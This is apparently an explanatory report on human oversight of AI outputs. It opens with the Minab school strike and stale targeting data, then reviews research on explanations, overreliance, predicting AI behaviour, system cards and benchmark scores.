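Berliner Zeitung, citing Bloomberg's reconstruction, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but filed a note about them in a system with no connection to the central database that planners later used. Data fusion can't reveal a conflict between two sources if it receives only one of them.

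Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the military had built up over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. On this account, more automation might have helped, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. The military experts Albergotti consulted did not know whether anyone had requested an image comparison. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it looked like an attack on given coordinates rather than an AI malfunction.

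Bloomberg's sources also describe old data and human error, but they give Maven a larger role in the error. The outdated label was entered into Maven with the other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag stale or contradictory information, but Bloomberg could not establish why they expected it to. If this account is right, Maven could have contributed to the error while working as designed, because people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data had been checked.

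CNN's sources put more weight on a decision by commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts telling staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". This fits poorly with the account that staff expected a warning and never got one. Both could be true if different people used different systems, or if the alerts were so common that nobody treated them as warnings. An official quoted in CNN's report, which Egypt Independent carried, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

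Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates that Maven failed technically during the strike. Bloomberg also reports that after the strike Palantir added functions that recheck intelligence and flag contradictions or reasons against a target. This suggests that such checks were feasible before the strike, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide them.

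About three dozen people, among them image specialists, lawyers and commanders, took part in the chain of decisions that led to the first missile. Berliner Zeitung points out that not all of them verified the building's label for themselves, and the Pentagon's investigators found that people along the chain placed great trust in it. A lawyer who correctly decides whether a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target adds no evidence that the building is such a facility. As with the copied radar report, many approvals that rest on one database entry add little evidence beyond the entry itself.

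Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, so one possible independent check was missing. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's own unit had gone from ten people to one. Bloomberg's reporting does not establish whether a review would have stopped the strike.

The inquiry could settle some of this. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Central Command's chief said in May that it was "coming to an end", but O'Connor found it still unpublished in late November. Until it is published, outsiders cannot say what reviewers saw on their screens, how much Maven's ranking contributed to the choice of the site, or whether Claude processed anything about it. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026),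 the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

### Displays that keep the disagreement visible

A fused display can still show its sources. The harbour screen could show the merged position at 120 with two faint marks at 100 and 140, each labelled with its instrument and the time of the reading. It could also count independent origins instead of reports, so a radar sighting relayed three times counts as one.

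Age needs similar treatment. Tracking software commonly widens the uncertainty around a moving object as time passes without a new reading, but the stated confidence in a label such as "military facility" tends to stay the same. If, for illustration, 2% of such buildings changed use each year, a label that was correct ten years ago would have about an 18% chance of being wrong today. Printing the date of the last check beside the label would give a reviewer some idea of this risk, and software could lower the stated confidence each year.

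Each of these additions has drawbacks. A reviewer with a thousand targets and a few minutes for each can't study the full history of every record, so the display has to pick out the ones that need attention. If it flags every old record, people will soon learn to click past the flags. If CNN's sources are right, the planners of the Iran campaign already had warnings about old records and overrode them. A stricter design would withhold approval until a named person had rechecked the record, but this would slow the campaign down. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them.

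Researchers have built displays along these lines, though user tests have been small. In *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, Braines (2024) developed Cogni-sketch, an open-source canvas on which analysts and software arrange evidence together as a network of linked items. Uncertainty can appear as its own item, which the analyst can open and inspect. In one example, the system offers an explanation because its sources are inconsistent, where an ordinary fused display might simply have merged them. Users can also correct the software by adding a rule for the situation at hand.

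In an experiment on intelligence analysis, twelve people used Cogni-sketch to explore a collection of tweets and assemble what they found into a story. They completed the task, and Braines recorded what they did and how usable they found the tool. A separate demonstration covered merging output from object-recognition software. The experiment therefore shows that people can work with such a canvas, but not that seeing disagreement between sources improves their decisions. A test closer to Minab would plant outdated labels in a long list of targets and count how many the reviewers caught under time pressure, with and without the dates on the screen.

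## Do explanations help people judge an AI system's output?

An explanation helps someone judge an AI system's output if it leads them to accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. Many users like explanations, and many follow advice more readily when it comes with one, but neither means they judge the advice better. The best-known experiments from around 2020 found little or no improvement in judgement. Later work found that explanations can help people when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task themselves.

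### Five ways to explain one recommendation

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a lower dose of a drug for an elderly patient. It gives every patient a score from 0 to 1 and recommends a lower dose when the score is above 0.6. The average patient scores 0.50, and this one scores 0.69. The doctor might see any of these explanations:

| Form | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words "kidney function declining", marked in the patient's notes |
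| Feature weights | Age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15 |
| Examples | Three earlier patients with similar records, two of whom had side effects at the full dose |
| Counterfactual | "With normal kidney function, the system would have kept the current dose" |
| Written reason | "The kidneys are clearing the drug slowly, so it could build up at the current dose" |

The example weights come from *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026); the rest of the case is invented.

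Each weight measures how far one fact moved the score from the average, so 0.50 + 0.12 − 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.69. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates such weights by adding the patient's facts one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected score. The change can depend on which facts came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order (six for three facts). Because of this averaging, the doctor can't work out the counterfactual by subtracting 0.15 from 0.69. If poor kidney function matters more in older patients, the score with normal kidneys could be well below 0.54. To find a counterfactual, software changes the input and reruns the system, usually looking for the smallest change that reverses the recommendation.

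Highlights often come from LIME, a method that deletes different words from the notes, runs the system on each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The display then marks the words with the largest weights. Examples come from a search for past patients whose records resemble this one. Written reasons can come from a person or a language model, and they may be medically sound even if the system's score depended on something else.

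The doctor can't tell from any of these alone whether the lower dose is right. The weight of +0.15 shows that the system used the kidney test, but not whether the laboratory tested the right patient's blood or whether that weight is sensible. The doctor has to know these things already or look them up.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them follow its advice will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the advice.

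Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI, a small language model of the time, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and one or two written sentences for the logic questions.

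In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, which used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer scored 88%. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but gains when it was right roughly made up for this. For book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, though Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people anyway.

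The researchers also tried presenting the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their final answers were not significantly better. Replacing the software's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand didn't help either, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem. Still, on the beer task, 70% of participants rated the AI's help as useful when it came with the hand-picked, two-sided explanations, compared with 57% when the AI showed only its confidence.

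### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely assess each explanation on its merits and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt a quick decision to make the user think. Medicine and aviation used the idea earlier, in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

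In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion at once, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for each substitute. In the forcing designs, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it.

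| Right ingredient removed | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the other two and the AI's 75% accuracy. Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people without any AI. Everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 8% reflects the combined effect of both, and the explanation may have contributed little to it.

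The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same with a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A hospital might still want forcing, because accepting a dangerous dose can do far more harm than questioning a safe one. But doctors might resist it, since participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task of choosing both ingredients correctly, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong.

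### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explained overreliance as a choice about effort. On their account, people weigh up, often without realising it, whether checking is worthwhile. In a simplified form, a person checks an output when

c < p × L,

where c is the effort of checking, p is how likely the person thinks it is that the output is wrong, and L is what a mistake would cost them. The person must also find checking easier than doing the task from scratch.

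Suppose the bookkeeper thinks that 5% of the agent's corrections are wrong, and that each mistake would take an hour to sort out. Checking a correction is then worth up to three minutes of the bookkeeper's time. The bookkeeper will accept a correction unchecked if checking it means searching through bank statements for ten minutes. But checking may take only one minute if the explanation links to the two invoices that the agent flagged as duplicates.

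This account explains the earlier disappointing results. To check the highlighted words in a beer review, a person has to read the review, which is most of the task. The explanation hardly reduces c, so people have no more reason to check than before.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, using mazes with four exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are much harder to solve by eye, it reduced this overreliance and improved accuracy, though the researchers hadn't planned the accuracy comparison.

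The format of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") relied on wrong answers as much as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance also fell, as the account predicts, when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read or that came with harder mazes.

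Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because every wrong path crosses a wall, which anyone can recognise. A wrong dose has no such visible sign. The blue path also depends on software that can recognise an illegal step. Such software exists for some work, such as bookkeeping, where a program can test whether a ledger balances without knowing what the entries should be. But where such a test exists, the system could run it before showing the user anything.

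If fluent reasons make an output seem more likely to be right, the user has less reason to check it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations than when they saw only its predictions. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed. Those who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to decide, so time spent on an explanation is not a good sign that someone has checked the answer.

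The mixed results make sense if explanations affect both how hard an answer is to check and how convincing it seems. Highlighting the path through a large maze makes the answer much easier to check but reveals little about how capable the AI is. A polished paragraph about a dose may make the recommendation more convincing, but the doctor still has to look up the same tests to check it.

### Combining hundreds of experiments

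*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores, and more to whether people or AI are better at a task and how to divide the work between them.

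Who was better at the task mattered a great deal. Where people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the studies in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
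| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for explanations, because the people who most need help are the least able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

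This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). This differs from the 2024 result, but it is weak evidence that explanations improve judgement. People can do better than they would alone just by following a better AI more often, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues identified in the early studies. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the result as exploratory. Studies that include explanations may differ from the others in other ways, such as the task or the participants.

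A better test would measure the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by showing them at different stages of the same decision. It concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies, whose results on trust, understanding and performance were often inconsistent.

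This question is hard to answer partly because researchers often measure something other than how well people judge the output. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, which it defines as users' confidence in the system's competence. It lists 23 that measured how well people did the task and only two that measured reliance. A hospital that chose a display based on trust scores could choose the one that doctors question least.

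### Shortening the explanation

A shorter explanation should help if effort is the obstacle. In interviews first published in 2025, Meske and colleagues asked six AI experts about standard explanation displays, and three described them as overwhelming. One said that having "30 plots slapped down" and having to search through them led to anger and distrust. The experts came from the researchers' own professional network, so the interviews can't show how common the complaint is.

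Meske and colleagues also interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care. They noted that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and that some felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even without fully understanding the system's logic. Shortening an explanation can therefore make it easier to check but also make people less inclined to check it. Meske and colleagues propose that language models explain recommendations in the user's professional terms and reveal detail gradually, but they haven't tested their designs on users. They also cite a 2026 study by Papenkordt and colleagues, in which numerical measures of certainty helped people find errors, while verbal explanations increased reliance and combining the two increased blind trust.

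**COGAM.** A designer can also measure the effort a display demands and limit it. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, did this for charts that explain how a model predicts house prices from 12 features. One common type of model adds up a separate curve for each feature:

price = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁₂).

Showing the model in full takes 12 line charts. A simpler model gives each feature one number, which a single bar can show, but a bar can't show that an effect levels off or reverses. COGAM keeps curves where the shape matters, uses bars where the relationship is nearly straight, and drops features that add little.

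To measure cognitive load, Abdul and colleagues counted visual chunks, much as Miller counted items in memory. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks, one for each section between turning points. They then timed 305 people studying charts that they would later have to reproduce from memory. The logarithm of reading time rose by 0.039 for each section of a curve, 0.048 for each bar, and 0.071 for each straight line on its own chart. The published formula counts a bar as 0.686 of a curve section, but these figures imply about 1.2, so the formula probably understates the load from bars. The fitted equation, which also included people's age and recall, explained only about a third of the variation.

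The software generates many versions of the model and records the accuracy and load of each. On two of the four datasets, some versions were about as accurate as the full set of curves and demanded no more effort than the bars. Abdul and colleagues chose one such version of the house price model to test on new participants. People read it about as quickly as the bars and faster than the full curves, and they remembered it better than the curves. When asked how much the price would change if one feature changed, people with the full curves gave the most accurate answers, followed by people with the COGAM version and then people with the bars.

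Of the 1,858 people who attempted the study by Abdul and colleagues, only 398 passed the initial test of reading charts. The researchers conclude that most ordinary users aren't well enough prepared to interpret explanations presented as charts. The participants who passed could read and remember the shorter charts, but they never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the study doesn't show whether the charts help people catch errors.

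**Model reconciliation** leaves out whatever a particular user already knows, whereas COGAM gives every user the same charts. Researchers at Arizona State University introduced it in 2017 for planning software, which chooses sequences of actions. The software lists the differences between its own model and an estimate of the user's mental model. It then looks for the smallest set of differences that, once added to the user's model, would make the system's choice the best one by that model.

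In the hospital, the doctor and the system may agree on 40 facts about the patient and differ on three: this morning's kidney test, the patient's current weight, and a painkiller that another department prescribed yesterday. If the kidney result alone is enough to justify the lower dose, the explanation is one sentence: "This morning's kidney test was much worse than last month's." The doctor can check it by opening one laboratory report. The length of the explanation depends on how much the doctor's and the system's models disagree, so it can stay short even when the system is complex. But finding the explanation can be slow, because 20 differences form more than a million possible sets and the software needs shortcuts to search them.

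The smallest explanation can also mislead. The doctor might accept the lower dose because of the kidney test, then learn the patient's new weight, which favours the old dose. The painkiller may still justify the lower dose, but the explanation left it out. A stricter version of the method adds facts until no remaining difference could overturn the recommendation, which makes the explanation longer.

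Model reconciliation was designed to change the user's view to match the system's, so it treats the system's model as correct. It can still expose some errors. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the explanation directs the doctor to the false result. But if the doctor and the system both have the wrong weight for the patient, the explanation won't mention it, because they agree on it. The method also needs a good estimate of what the user believes. A hospital could record which test results the doctor has opened, but the doctor may not have read or remembered them.

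## Can people learn to predict what an AI system will do and what it can do?

Someone who uses an AI system every day needs to predict what it will do with the next input and which tasks it can do well. In experiments, people have learned to predict the behaviour of very complex systems, as long as the systems followed a familiar idea. People are worse at predicting what an AI system can do, partly because they expect the same tasks to be hard for an AI system as for a person. Developers and testing firms publish summaries of what models can do, but researchers have rarely tested whether those summaries help users predict when a model will succeed or fail.

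### Guessing how a feed ranks its posts

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people in the United States to work out how a social media feed ranked political posts. Each person saw a feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told its rule. The feed showed six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six very low, and participants could add more. After studying the feed for at least a minute, they answered ten practice questions with feedback and then 30 test questions without feedback. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would score 50%.

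Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions. Its concept had to be familiar enough to come readily to mind. It also had to be a single concept, in the sense that a chess master's chunk is a single item. Finally, the algorithm had to apply the concept much as the person would. These four algorithms show how the conditions can fail:

| Posts ranked by | Familiar concept | Single concept | Agrees with the person's use |
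|---|---|---|---|
| How factual the post sounds, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

People averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the others. Even on the hardest algorithm in the first group, they scored 79.6%, compared with 61.6% on the easiest in the second. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no significant difference.

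People correctly predicted GPT-4o's ratings of how factual a post sounded about 80% of the time or better, while those who saw the comma ranking did little better than chance, even though GPT-4o, a large language model, is far more complex than a program that counts commas. Most people already know the difference between a factual report and an opinion, but few would think to look at the punctuation. The result is compatible with the worst-case limits on short explanations because those limits apply to matching a system on every input, and each question here only compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth.

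Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. Those who described it completely correctly scored 97.5% on average, and those who were completely wrong scored 55%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the rule. Telling people to look at the commas might have solved much of the problem, though this wasn't tested. Without that hint, people looked for what they expected to find. When the ranking had nothing to do with likes, replies or views, 44% still thought it did.

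Some people predicted well with the wrong rule. One participant, whose feed used the formula with likes, retweets and views, put the shorter post first and scored 87%. A mental model like this works only while the correlation behind it holds. The bookkeeper might believe that the agent matches payments by invoice number when it matches them by amount, and not notice the mistake until two invoices are for the same sum.

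The experiment covered one kind of algorithm, a few minutes of exposure, and choices between two very different posts. Unlike real feeds, none of the algorithms was personalised or changed over time. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition. Adding noise to a ranking also makes it harder to predict, even for someone who knows the rule. Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting a system's errors often requires some knowledge of how it works inside.

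People may also predict the direction of a system's behaviour correctly but misjudge its strength. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions for empathy correlated fairly well (r = 0.68) with a measure taken from the model's activations, but they consistently misjudged how strong the traits would be. Because the study compared predictions with activations, it doesn't show how much the chatbot's replies would have surprised participants.

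### What one right answer suggests about the next

Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every task, so people judge it from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function, written b(x | x′, f). After a person sees model f's answer to question x′, b(x | x′, f) is the probability they assign to the model answering another question, x, correctly.

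Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another, using questions from 79 tasks. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for instance, from its correct answer about a television comedy. The changes people did make followed a pattern that a small language model could learn from the survey. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, it could tell them apart 81% of the time.

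MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that participants were quite good at judging whether a person who had answered one question correctly would answer a related one correctly, but much worse when the answers came from a language model. One model in the study, Llama-2 70B, solved an economics problem but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in an almost identical one.

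These mistakes matter because users choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)),

where h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The choice of questions depends on what the user believes about the model. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and the user realises this and asks it nothing else. Every answer is right. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable kind. The user sees a few impressive answers, decides that B is good at all mathematics, and divides the questions equally among the three subjects. Only two thirds of B's answers are right, even though B can do everything that A can and more.

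Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's estimated beliefs matched each model's answers, penalising misplaced confidence more heavily as the stakes rose. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who would rely on a model if it was more likely right than wrong. But it had the worst score, 0.379, for a user who required 99% confidence, slightly below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much smaller model. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

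The results for real models support this less strongly than the calculus example suggests. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and judging by the figures, this confidence was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The score barely reflects that GPT-4 gets fewer questions wrong, so its users could still meet fewer errors overall. The beliefs also came from software trained on the survey, whose respondents saw only one answer at a time.

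### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these mistaken inferences because they assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People therefore take failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence and success on a hard one as a sign of brilliance. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem right. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's answers.

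A second experiment tested how people act on such beliefs. Participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each one whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this would solve 72% of the problems, compared with 66% if the AI got them all. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the same AI appeared as an anonymous "black box", only 15% did. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a human-like design can make a system's abilities harder to judge.

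Misjudgement can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers were mistakes a person might make, like responding to a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were equally useless but much stranger, like responding to the same question with advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger kind, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

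People seem to make similar mistakes when they predict an AI system's choices. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predict the choices of other people much more accurately than those of generative AI, and that they project their own preferences onto the AI.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), errors on easy diagrams did not reduce people's use of an AI system significantly more than errors on hard ones. The 577 participants used the system to produce diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, and they used it less when they saw more errors. Every task was a diagram, so an easy mistake may have seemed to reveal less about the system than it would across a wider range of work.

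### How experience changes expectations

More experience should correct a bad first impression, though sometimes slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three tasks to do with the same simulated assistant, which was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants answered themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

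Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In their version, the change after each answer is

(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held the original belief. Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. One wrong answer should lower it by 0.7/10, or 7 percentage points. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required.

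Participants also carried their beliefs from one job to the next. Someone who finished a job with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as rational, which seems too strict because success at one task is usually some evidence of general competence. In this experiment that evidence was misleading, because the assistant was good at questions about pictures and bad at grammar. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake by trusting an agent with invoices because it writes good emails. The bookkeeper would also learn more slowly than these participants, who saw the right answer after every round.

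Advertising also makes it harder for people to learn what an AI system can do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected what they had been led to expect more than how the models performed. People can also expect too little of agents. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) assumed that an agent would need source material to make slides, and was surprised when it did the research itself.

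### System cards

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, safety tests and known problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to the software developer Willison (2026). At 233 words a minute, it would take about nine hours to read, assuming 400 words a page.

Important details can be hard to find in a document of that length. Another reader, and then Willison, pointed out a passage in which Anthropic said it had limited Claude's effectiveness when users ask for help developing frontier language models. Anyone planning to use Claude for that work would want to know this. Anthropic also corrected several details in the card two days after publication, including the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test.

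Anthropic released the next card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, less than three months after the first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a blog post of about 4,500 words, covers that card's 200-odd pages by focusing on what had changed. This works for regular readers but helps newcomers less. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) similarly describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a new reader may need all three.

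Other developers write much less. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined model cards, the equivalent documents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found that popular ones had a median length of 451 words if popularity is measured by downloads, or 483 if it is measured by likes. Most people could read that in about two minutes. Of 18 popular cards it examined more closely, most of them longer than this, 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. Models are difficult to compare whatever the length of these documents, because many system cards don't present their information in a comparable form (*Blueprints of Trust*, 2025).

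There is little published evidence on who reads system cards or what readers learn from them. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) is the closest test, though of a related document. It compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. The 235 participants were developers, compliance experts and members of the public, and they had to write an email recommending or rejecting the system. The compliance experts gave the card a score of 69 and the report 58. People found the card quicker to understand, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions. The study measured how useful the documents were for writing the email, so it doesn't show whether readers could predict when the system would fail.

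### What a single score hides

Rankings are quick to read, but AI systems with the same overall score can differ on particular kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines the results of several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score, although Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. That month, the firm also reported results from a test of answering professional questions from long PDF documents, the kind of work a bookkeeper might need. Astra met every requirement on 33.2% of tasks and Fable on 26.2%, so even Astra missed at least one requirement about two thirds of the time.

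In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second overall. But on the firm's test of factual knowledge, the model at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. This percentage, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October.

The difference is large for anyone who relies on the answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions, so more than a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second has a rate of 4%, it gives about two wrong answers, or 3% of its total. A user who can't check the facts would do much better with the second model, but a user who wants ideas and can check them easily might not care.

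The index already includes the factual knowledge test, but averaging it with other tests hides its result. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists ten tests in version 4.3, while Artificial Analysis lists nine in version 5.0.1, some of them new. A score of 57 therefore means different things in the two versions.

Even an average of relevant tests can mislead if the user's work has a different mix of tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows that a system performs worse in use than on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) when an organisation relies most on the tasks the system does worst. Suppose an agent reads 98% of typed invoices correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones. It would score about 94% on a benchmark with nine typed invoices for every handwritten one, but would read only about 71% correctly at a firm where 70% of invoices are handwritten.

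### Scoring abilities separately

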